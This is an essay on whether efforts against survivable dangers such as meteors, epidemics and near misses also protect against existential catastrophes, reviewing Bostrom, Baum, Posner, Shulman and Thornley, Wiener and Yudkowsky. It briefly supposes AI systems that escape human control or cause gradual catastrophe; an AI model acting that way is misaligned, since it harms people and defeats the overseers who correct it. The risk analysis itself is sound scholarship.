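# Can smaller dangers motivate protection against all-or-nothing threats?

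## How a smaller danger could lead to protection against a larger one

In February 2013 an asteroid estimated to be about 20 metres wide (National Geographic, 2013) exploded in the air near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave broke windows across the region, and The Planetary Society's *What was the Chelyabinsk meteor event?* reports that 1,500 people went to hospitals and clinics, mostly with cuts from flying glass. A far larger asteroid could throw up enough dust to stop farming for years and end civilisation. People who experienced the smaller explosion have a reason to want protection from asteroids. Would the protection they ask for also work against the larger one?

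A *precedent* is a survivable event that shares a cause or a remedy with a larger threat. An ordinary epidemic is a precedent for a pandemic that kills nearly everyone, a nuclear false alarm for a nuclear war, and a faulty AI system for one that escapes human control. *Spillover* is protection against the larger threat that results from efforts people made because of the precedent.

### What makes a threat all-or-nothing

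An *all-or-nothing threat* is a danger that would end civilisation or ruin it permanently if it fully occurred, so it can happen at most once. This is roughly what philosophers call an existential risk. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that first defined that concept, sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. The bad outcome would annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Bostrom classes even a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

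Bostrom's later definition, from 2013, specifies that the potential at stake is for desirable development. If humanity survived forever under a totalitarian government it could not remove, that would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) uses this case to show that an existential catastrophe does not require extinction.

People learned to live with fires, epidemics and car crashes by trial and error. After an accident, survivors find out why it happened, change something, and see from the next accident whether the change helped. This works only if people survive and can still act, which is why Bostrom calls the reactive approach unworkable for existential risks. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, for example, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have,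 but the test was not an acceptable way to find out, because if the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to learn from it.

A long run without a catastrophe is also poor evidence of safety. Only a civilisation that has survived can look back over its record, so that record will contain no such catastrophe, however great the danger was. Bostrom raises this problem for natural disasters, where humanity's long survival might otherwise seem to prove that the risk is small.

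Threats do differ in how much time they leave once they have begun. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), write the probability that a given danger kills everyone as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. An epidemic starts with a few patients, so doctors can apply what they learned in the last outbreak while the new one is still small. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because the damage is global almost from the moment of impact. Nobody can practise on the early stage of a large strike, so the practice has to come from smaller asteroids or from another source.

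### Why such threats attract too little effort

Even people who accept that a threat of this kind is real have weak reasons to pay for protection. Protection against the end of civilisation is a global public good, so everybody enjoys it whether or not they helped to pay for it.

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates the expected yearly loss from a global catastrophe. It starts from a world economy of $70 trillion a year and discounts future output at 3% a year, which makes all future output worth more than $2,000 trillion today. It then assumes a 10% chance of a catastrophe within the century, spread evenly over the years, and a loss of a tenth of that value if the catastrophe comes. The expected loss is 0.1% × 10% × $2,000 trillion, or $200 billion a year. The 10% chance is uncertain, since it rests on the opinions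 of participants at a 2008 conference. If that estimate is right, a country with 5% of the world economy would bear about $10 billion of the yearly loss. On a purely national calculation, it would refuse any programme that cost more than that, even one that removed the whole danger, and it would do better still to let other countries pay.

Most of the people who stand to gain are not yet born and have no say in the decision. Living people give some weight to the future, but less and less the further ahead it is, and the drop is quick. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) cites a study by Johannesson and Johansson in which people discounted lives saved 20 years ahead at 25% a year and lives saved 100 years ahead at 8% a year. Compounded, these rates mean that people valued one life saved today as much as about 87 lives saved in 20 years, or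 about 2,200 saved in a century.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute brief, risks tend to capture attention after an event of the same type. For an all-or-nothing threat, that is too late. Because no one has experienced such a loss, there are no past frequencies to draw on, and any estimate of its probability is partly speculative. Governments that have to share the cost of protection must first agree on which estimate to trust.

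Protection against smaller dangers is easier to motivate in all these respects. Someone whose window is broken survives, remembers what happened and will benefit from whatever prevents it from happening again. If that person's demand for protection also led to protection against the larger threat, the neglect of that threat would matter much less.

### Three kinds of precedent

Some precedents are smaller instances of the same hazard, as the Chelyabinsk meteor was. They cause damage and show how the hazard works, at least at that size. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Survivors would learn a great deal about nuclear war from it, though perhaps not enough about what thousands of warheads would do to the climate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an event capable of causing extinction would probably have some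 feature without precedent in human history, and a smaller instance would give no information about that feature.

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which President Kennedy put the odds of a nuclear holocaust at between one in three and even. A near miss can come much closer to disaster than any small accident does. It also leaves no damage, so people can take it as evidence either that the safeguards almost failed or that they held.

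The smaller danger may also be a different harm that shares a cause or remedy with the larger threat. For example, diets high in meat are linked to obesity, and livestock farming adds to climate change. Someone who eats less meat to lose weight reduces both problems, even if they have never heard of climate change. Such a harm can motivate protection, but people learn nothing about the larger threat from it.

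### Five routes from a precedent to protection

Most simply, a precedent can persuade people to pay for measures that work against both dangers, as disease monitoring, drug stockpiles and quarantine drills work against both ordinary epidemics and the worst pandemics. Bostrom thinks that spending more of defence budgets on such programmes would probably be worthwhile even if one ignored extinction. In the product above, halving g halves p, whatever the motive. With invented values of 10% for c, 50% for g and 2% for e, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. If a health ministry buys monitoring because of influenza, and the monitoring also halves g for the deadlier disease, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000.

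People can misjudge how well a measure against a smaller danger also protects against a larger one. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Vaccination still helped, but far less than anyone planning for an ordinary disease would have hoped.

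A precedent can also change beliefs. People may find it hard to take existential risks seriously because they have never witnessed one, and a smaller event can give them a related experience. After the meteor, people in Chelyabinsk knew firsthand that dangerous rocks fall from the sky. This works only if people connect the small event with the large threat, whereas disease monitoring reduces the risk from a severe pandemic even if they don't make that connection.

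Smaller dangers can also improve technique, the practical knowledge that comes from studying what went wrong. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted traffic to the airport, which was too congested to keep taxiing planes away from those taking off, as airports usually do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the accident to show that one emergency can disable the safeguards against another, a lesson that applies equally to two global catastrophes in quick succession.

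The response to a smaller danger sometimes leaves behind an institution or a law. President Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of terrorists, and Baum argues that they also strengthened the norm against any use of the weapons. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, suggests more broadly that a civilisation that deals well with nuclear, pandemic and environmental dangers would have more resources, better coordination and better foresight when a threat of extinction arrived. This is plausible for general skills such as forecasting, but less obvious for an institution with a narrow mandate, whose staff may have no authority to act on anything larger.

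Finally, a smaller danger can lead to technology that also works against a larger one. For example, a broad antiviral drug developed against seasonal influenza might work against an engineered virus that did not exist when the research began. Unlike a monitoring system that is already running, the drug protects nobody from the new virus until someone decides to use it against that virus. New technology can also add to the danger. Bostrom considers advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security in most cases, and some research on viruses is as useful for making weapons as for making vaccines.

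### Threats that come in degrees

Extinction is all-or-nothing, but climate change and ozone loss come in degrees, so a measure that stops half of the pollution prevents much of the damage. Bostrom argues that a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough even if some firms evade it, whereas a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines that could consume the biosphere might be fatal. Success with ozone is therefore weaker evidence about all-or-nothing threats than it looks.

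Climate change may still pose an all-or-nothing threat. Bostrom classes moderate warming as endurable, but if the climate is much more sensitive than scientists expect, continued use of fossil fuels could set off a catastrophic shift. Nuclear war and pandemics are hard to classify. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it is unclear how plausibly either could cause extinction, though a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also count as all-or-nothing.

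A loss can also be permanent without being total. MacAskill and Assadi argue that futures in which humanity survives could vary greatly in value, although Bostrom has called extinction "quite dichotomous". They imagine a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction from biological weapons but permanently makes civilisation 5% less valuable.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual catastrophe in which smaller disruptions from AI build on one another until they cross a critical threshold. The smaller harms would then be parts of the catastrophe as well as precedents for it, so reducing them would directly reduce the larger threat.

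### Three positions on spillover

Baum holds that measures people would take anyway, because of nearer dangers or for unrelated benefits, could remove a large part of the total risk and probably most of it. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, argues in a 2016 article and in a lecture at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, that societies mismanage rare catastrophes. He argues that the best reason for precautions is that societies cannot learn from experience of such catastrophes. The remaining view is that whether protection against smaller dangers extends to larger ones depends on identifiable conditions, such as whether the same measure works at both scales and whether somebody has a workable proposal ready when the smaller event occurs.

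## The view that smaller and nearer dangers can pay for most protection

Baum agrees that people should prevent global catastrophes for the sake of the far future, by which he means anything beyond the next several thousand years. His 2015 paper in *Futures* is about how much protection people would support without that argument, because many do not accept it. In one study he cites, people thought that humanity should plan mainly for about the next 20 years. In another, people were willing to give up more money for close friends and relatives than for distant acquaintances, and they would presumably give up even less for strangers thousands of years from now. Neither study addressed the far-future argument directly, but they suggest that a campaign based on it would fail to persuade many people.

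### Catastrophes that could come soon, and measures with other uses

Almost every catastrophe on Baum's list could happen in the near future. At any time, a false alarm could start a nuclear war or a new virus could start a pandemic. The exceptions are a few astronomical events, such as the Sun's warming, which will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, and any catastrophe that might follow from sending messages to very distant alien civilisations. Someone who cares only about the near future therefore has a reason to want protection from nearly all of the listed catastrophes. Baum admits that this reason is sometimes too weak, since many people care little even about a catastrophe several decades away.

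He therefore looks for motives unrelated to catastrophe. Climate researchers use the term *co-benefits* for a measure's benefits beyond its main purpose. Insulating a house to cut emissions, for example, also lowers the heating bill. Disaster planners use the term *mainstreaming* for building protection into something people already do. A town already drawing up a development plan can design it to reduce damage from a hurricane's storm surge.

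Baum applies both ideas to eight categories of risk:

| Risk | When it could happen | Other reasons to reduce it | Costly measure that may need the far-future argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Near or far future | Money, health, happiness | A high carbon tax |
| Emerging technologies | Near future only | Risks from other technologies | Giving up the technology |
| Large-scale violence | Near or far future | Money, less small-scale violence | Immediate nuclear disarmament |
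| Pandemics | Near or far future | Everyday public health | Blockading whole islands |
| Natural disasters | Near or far future | Smaller disasters | Refuges that do not depend on the Earth's surface |
| Physics experiments | Near future only | Money | None |
| Contact with extraterrestrials | Near or far future | Science, entertainment | None |
| Unknown risks | Near or far future | Other risks | Supplies sent into space, to return in the far future |

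Some of these measures appeal to people who have never thought about extinction. A study by the consulting firm McKinsey found that many cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would save money for whoever made them, especially through more efficient buildings and transport. Food stockpiles and disease monitoring help in ordinary disasters as well as global ones. Baum suggests that governments and companies could build a refuge for survivors into a space mission they already plan for science, prestige or asteroid mining. Large particle physics experiments cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so cancelling a risky one would save money, though Baum expects people who value the research to dispute that this is a benefit.

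These motives may be too weak for the measures in the last column. Britain or Japan could cut itself off from the world at the first alert of an outbreak, or even permanently, but this would cause great hardship for the people living there. Giving up biotechnology would mean giving up the cures it might produce. Engineers might be able to drill around a supervolcano and draw off its heat, but the geothermal energy would probably not cover the cost.

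Nuclear disarmament is an even harder case for this view. If nuclear weapons deter war, as many people believe, immediate disarmament might reduce the risk of a global catastrophe while allowing more small wars. Someone who worried only about the small wars would have a reason to keep the weapons.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

Baum lists motives without measuring how strong they are. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, had tried to put numbers on the question in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He argued that some measures against extinction are worth their cost even to people who care only about their own generation and the next. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, explains the method, which Posner called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides what a society spends each year on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, which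 gives the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. If the best estimate of the probability is much higher, the society should spend more.

In a talk reported by Reason magazine, Posner considered a terrorist attack with a disease that kills 100 million Americans. He valued the loss at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which would be about right if the yearly chance were 1 in 500,000. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to want more spending, even if they don't believe the attack would end civilisation.

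Posner's asteroid figures support the view even more strongly. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide would kill most or all people, and one strikes roughly every 50 to 100 million years. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, and Posner put the yearly chance at 1 in 250,000. He valued lives at only $50,000 each in the larger strike, because he thought people care much less about risks below one in a million. Parson finds the reasons for this reduction unpersuasive. If a life is instead valued at $2 million in both cases, and each death in the larger strike still counts twice, as Posner had it, to allow for future lives not lived, then the larger asteroid causes an expected loss of $240 million a year at one strike every 100 million years. The smaller one causes an expected loss of $12 billion a year, 50 times as much. A government that ignored extinction would still have nearly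 all of the financial reason to search for asteroids, and a telescope that can find a two-kilometre asteroid can also find a ten-kilometre one.

Posner's ratio does not account for whether prevention is possible. As Parson points out, if no measure can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, however large the loss. Justifying a programme also requires an estimate of how much it would reduce the danger.

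### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley give such an estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They advise longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, to leave the value of future generations out of the case they make to governments. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments now spend.

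They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of one in the next hundred years, which are 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% in any one decade. Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive during the next decade, so each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9 of that decade's risk. For the average American, this is about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

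Their proposed programme includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network to search waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on this, they use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they have together paid $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation uses values from about $7 million to $16.5 million, with $11.8 million as its main figure. Shulman and Thornley take the lowest and calculate as follows:

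- Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points (5/9 of 0.1).
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion today.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

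The least certain number is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar, since the programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand worlds like ours, but they do not derive it from evidence about the measures. Counting only living Americans, the programme breaks even at about 0.08 points, or 4% of the total risk, which seems modest. But if the risk were a tenth of what they assume, and the programme removed the same share of it, the benefit to living Americans would be about $52 billion, less than the programme's cost.

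The argument is stronger for pandemics because it does not depend on guesses about unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Reducing their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. The programme's pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented one COVID-sized pandemic in five, even if nobody ever engineered a worse one.

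Those measures also account for most of the itemised budget. About $300 billion of the $320 billion is for pandemics, and nuclear war and AI get up to $10 billion each. The danger of a survivable pandemic could therefore justify more than nine-tenths of the cost. But more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates comes from AI, and there has been no AI disaster comparable to COVID-19 from which to estimate a yearly frequency. The AI measures are cheap, but the argument for them still depends on believing that an unprecedented catastrophe could happen.

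Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made the same case in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He cites an economic model in which it is worth spending 1% of national income each year to reduce the danger from AI, even if future generations are given no weight.

### Safety from small failures

In these arguments, a smaller or nearer danger gives people a reason to pay for protection. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that small dangers also make societies better at coping with large ones. He contrasted *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing harm, with *resilience*, which means learning from harm after it happens and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

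An article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky for the economics website Econlib explains why. Anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse, and they rarely know all of that. Resilience needs general resources such as wealth, knowledge and good organisation, which people can use against problems nobody foresaw. Societies build these resources by trying many things and correcting the ones that fail. The article notes that the American death rate from pneumonia and influenza has fallen by 88% since 1900, and the rate from accidents by half.

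Wildavsky went further with his "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. If a government rescues every large firm from bankruptcy, for example, the economy loses its ability to adapt. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, accepts much of this but disputes the history. People discovered many hazards by monitoring public health, and governments did much of that monitoring to prevent harm. Falling death rates are therefore evidence for anticipation as well as for trial and error. Short also warns that the biosphere may be approaching a level of damage from which it cannot recover.

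Wildavsky had allowed for such cases. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes how the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, in which case people would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". All-or-nothing threats are difficulties of this kind. The rule of sacrifice assumes that the rest of a system survives when one part fails, as other firms survive when one goes bankrupt, whereas a virus that escapes from one laboratory can infect everyone. Wildavsky's argument still supports building general resources through small failures, and those resources could help while a larger danger is at an early stage. The hope that developers will learn to control AI from its minor accidents rests on the same reasoning and has the same limit.

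### Are the other motives strong enough?

Baum's conclusion that measures with other motives could probably remove most of the total risk does not follow from his table. The table shows that most categories of risk have some measure with another motive, but it does not estimate how much risk each measure removes. Baum lists that calculation as a task for future research. Suppose nine of ten possible measures are popular for other reasons and together remove 10% of the risk, while the tenth is expensive, has no other use and removes 50%. The nine measures that other motives support would then provide only a sixth of the possible risk reduction.

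People can also have a good reason to do something and still not do it. If insulation pays for itself and owners still don't install it, saving money is evidently not enough of a reason for them. COVID-19 is a harder test of the view, because the loss was enormous and recent. The Biden administration requested $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, but the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 contained only about $2 billion in new spending. Shulman and Thornley report that funding to prevent future pandemics has not grown much since 2019, though they calculate that the risk of another pandemic like COVID-19 would alone justify far more.

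They attribute the gap to the public-good problem, which discourages individuals from campaigning for protection just as it discourages countries from paying for it. They expect longtermists, who care about more than their own safety, to do the campaigning. The argument presented to governments would then leave out the far future, even though concern for it would motivate the people presenting the argument.

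Other motives can also lead governments to choose the wrong measures. Leigh, in the Australian Treasury lecture, says that politics favours "preventing modest disasters rather than avoiding Armageddon", because voters notice a rescue more readily than a disaster that never came. Even a government that followed cost-benefit analysis perfectly would have a similar bias. Ord estimates that full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening this century but only a 0.1% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley accept that a government counting only near-term deaths would therefore spend more on preventing nuclear war, and less on reducing the risks from AI and pandemics, than one concerned with humanity's survival. They also say that much US biosecurity spending is poorly suited to the most extreme biological threats.

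Refuges are the clearest example, because they become less useful for anything else as they are better suited to the worst case. Baum says that refuges also help in smaller disasters, but that the most advanced ones, which could operate without the Earth's surface, may need the far-future argument to justify them. Shulman and Thornley reach the same conclusion because a refuge would save only a small fraction of the people alive when a catastrophe struck. They would fund refuges with what citizens are willing to give for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they consider enough for extensive refuges.

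### Starting with what people will accept

Baum can reply that a modest measure that is adopted protects people better than an ideal one that isn't. He points out that economists spent decades calculating the best carbon tax while the actual tax in most of the world was zero. Baum would start with the cheap and popular measures and argue for the rest by appealing to the far future. He also thinks it is disrespectful and likely to backfire to expect people to drop what they care about because researchers have decided that something else matters more.

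Shulman and Thornley add that the costly measures may achieve less once the popular ones are in place. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of the total risk, but the second to be adopted would remove only a quarter of a point, because less risk would remain. For this reason, and because they think the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test, they expect a government that followed cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put the far future first.

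The calculation holds because both measures act on the same chain of events. Early detection of pathogens doesn't reduce the danger from an AI system, so a costly measure against AI would keep its full value after every popular pandemic measure was in place. The same is true of measures against biological threats if the popular ones work only against ordinary diseases.

Baum's starting point may also be too pessimistic about persuasion. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The figure was 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But giving a different answer in a survey requires no sacrifice, so these results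 don't show whether people would accept higher taxes to fund protection.

Baum's order of work also depends on having enough time to reach the unpopular measures. If an engineered virus appeared within ten years and the best protection against it was an unpopular measure, campaigners who had spent that time on insulation and food stockpiles would have started with the wrong measures.

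## The view that the largest threats must be argued for directly

Baum would begin with protection that people already want. Wiener thinks this approach is unreliable for the most extreme risks, because people usually come to want protection through experience.

Wiener's phrase "the tragedy of the uncommons" plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, used the phrase when discussing Posner's *Catastrophe*. He pointed out that societies often solve commons problems because the damage is gradual. Fish become scarce, prices rise, and people agree on rules before the last fish is gone. His examples of success are the US Clean Air Act and the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. A rare catastrophe may give no such warning, and it leaves little or no time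 to respond. Wiener developed the idea in his 2016 article. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in his lecture there he named unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence as the causes of neglect.

### Unavailability

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates this in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the reverse because words that begin with R are easier to recall.

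The same habit distorts how people see danger. According to *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall 2022), the average American is about as likely to die in an asteroid strike as in a plane crash. Strikes are far rarer, but one of them could kill most of the world's population. Flying seems more dangerous because planes crash often enough for people to remember. Films about asteroids don't correct this impression. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Posner's view that people can picture these disasters but find it hard to take the probabilities seriously without a historical record.

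Unavailability doesn't explain every case of neglect. In two 2018 online surveys that Rendall cites, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50%, yet few Americans treat the danger as a leading political issue. In the 1980s, researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem. The most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. If that is typical, convincing people that a threat is real will not be enough to make them act on it.

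Wiener conceded in 2005 that people also overreact to some rare dangers. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* gives the examples of nuclear power, which experts consider relatively safe and other people consider very risky, and terrorism, on which governments may spend too much. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on such risks, suggests how both neglect and overreaction can occur, since people tend to ignore a rare danger before it strikes and overestimate it afterwards. With an all-or-nothing threat, there would be no later period in which people could overestimate it. The pattern fits Wiener's observation that the public usually worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced, while experts worry more about rare and extreme ones.

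### Mass numbing

The second cause is that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues that Rendall describes, one war had eight times the death toll of another, but people judged it only twice as large. That is what one would expect if the felt size of a disaster grew with the cube root of the number of deaths:

felt size ∝ deaths^(1/3), so 8 times the deaths feels 8^(1/3) = 2 times as large

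If the same rule held for much larger numbers, which the study did not test, the death of 8 billion people would feel only ten times as bad as the death of 8 million.

The evidence for numbing is mixed. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original experiments with 4,799 people to test whether people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. Someone numb to large numbers prefers the first, because it is a larger share of the total. Two replications of one experiment found this preference, but three replications of the other found the opposite. Wiener also cites research in which people gave more to help one identified victim than to help many anonymous ones. According to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, a 2024 attempt to repeat one of those studies found no effect.

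There is better evidence that people overlook what would be lost beyond the deaths. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested why only 23% of their British participants judged extinction uniquely bad. When they told another group that the catastrophe would sterilize its victims rather than kill them, 47% judged extinction uniquely bad. With fewer deaths to think about, more people noticed that humanity would have no future. The effect was smaller in an American sample and not statistically significant.

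### Underdeterrence

The law discourages people from causing harm by making them pay for it. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion in court, so the threat of a lawsuit is the same whether its product might do $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion. If the product killed everyone, no one would be left to sue the company or hear the case.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) proposes a way around this for AI developers. Courts would award extra damages for harms that a company can afford to pay for but that could easily have been far worse. Suppose 10,000 such incidents could be expected for every catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If courts added $100 million to the damages for each incident, the developer would face the full expected cost of the catastrophe before it happened. But Weil says this fails if a threat is unlikely to produce smaller incidents first, and people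 disagree about whether AI will produce them.

### What Wiener proposes

In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) generally recommends that regulators monitor the effects of a rule, review it every few years and change it if it works badly. He makes an exception for existential risks, where waiting to learn is dangerous.

Wiener thinks the inability to learn from a mistake is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty, the reason people often give. The effects of a new food additive may be very uncertain, but a regulator can approve it, watch for illness and withdraw it. If a self-spreading organism killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or withdraw the organism, even if scientists had understood the danger quite well.

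Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can cause another. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. He wants governments to compare all the risks that a measure affects and look for measures that reduce several at once. A small example is the airbag, which saved adults but killed some children until regulators required children to sit in the back and car makers designed smarter airbags. Wiener and Baum both prefer measures with more than one benefit, but they differ over what to do when no such measure exists.

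One difficulty for Wiener's position is choosing which threats to argue for. As he wrote in 2005, the lower the probability one considers, the more catastrophes one can imagine. A society that waits for experience at least has a list of things that have gone wrong, while someone arguing from theory has to show why one threat deserves attention ahead of countless others that have also never happened.

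### Small hazards as a ceiling on what people expect

In Wiener's view, people learn too little about large dangers from small ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that they can also learn something false. He thinks most people who have experienced small hazards treat the worst thing they have seen as roughly the worst that can happen. His main evidence comes from research on people who live on flood plains.

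If he is right, dealing with small hazards can leave a society exposed to large ones whether it succeeds or fails. A society that has eliminated minor floods stops thinking about floods and builds on the flood plain, while one that still has them prepares only for minor floods. Similarly, after an influenza outbreak, a health ministry might buy enough hospital beds for the next outbreak and believe it was ready for a pandemic.

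Yudkowsky adds that people learn lessons that are too specific. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American aviation authority banned box-cutters from planes, but the country did not learn to prepare for unforeseen attacks. Vivid details also draw money away from broader protection. In one experiment, business students about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip, though the last policy included everything in the others. A precedent provides such details, so people may pay more to prevent a repeat of the same event than for protection that works against many events.

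Yudkowsky overstates the point when he writes that a society well protected against minor hazards will take no action against major ones. Governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids far larger than any that people have seen strike the Earth. Research on flood plains concerns residents and local managers, who may think differently from officials whose job is to plan for the worst case. His claim is more convincing as a description of what most people do when nobody has tried to persuade them.

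### The argument in premises

The case against relying on smaller dangers can be put as follows:

1. People make an effort to protect themselves against the kinds of events they have experienced.
2. Their experience contains only events that people survived.
3. Measures that are enough against those events need not be enough against the worst case.
4. So protection that follows from experience may leave people exposed to the worst case, and somebody has to argue for the rest directly.

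The second premise is true by definition for threats that would kill everyone. The first is a generalisation about human behaviour, and Baum could accept it, since he expects people to act on familiar dangers. He could not accept that the resulting measures leave most of the risk in place, so the third premise matters most. As stated, it is also too weak, because measures that *need not* be enough could still be enough nearly every time. Wiener and Yudkowsky need ordinary measures to fall short against the threats that make up most of the danger, and whether they do depends on the details of each threat. For example, a telescope that finds two-kilometre asteroids also finds larger ones, but a vaccine for an ordinary virus may fail against an engineered one.

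The first premise is also a problem for the direct approach, because if people only ever acted on experience, argument would be useless. The conclusion makes sense only if experience usually motivates protection and argument can sometimes replace it.

### Precautions that people took without a precedent

Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos investigated whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes the analysis by Emil Konopinski and colleagues, which found that it was not reasonable to expect a reaction to spread through the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed and recommended further work, but gave no figure for the risk.

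Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly said in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. When Kent made inquiries in 2000, the physicist Hans Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. The precaution took a few physicists some of their time. Since the result was reassuring, nobody found out whether the project's leaders would have given up the bomb because of a calculation.

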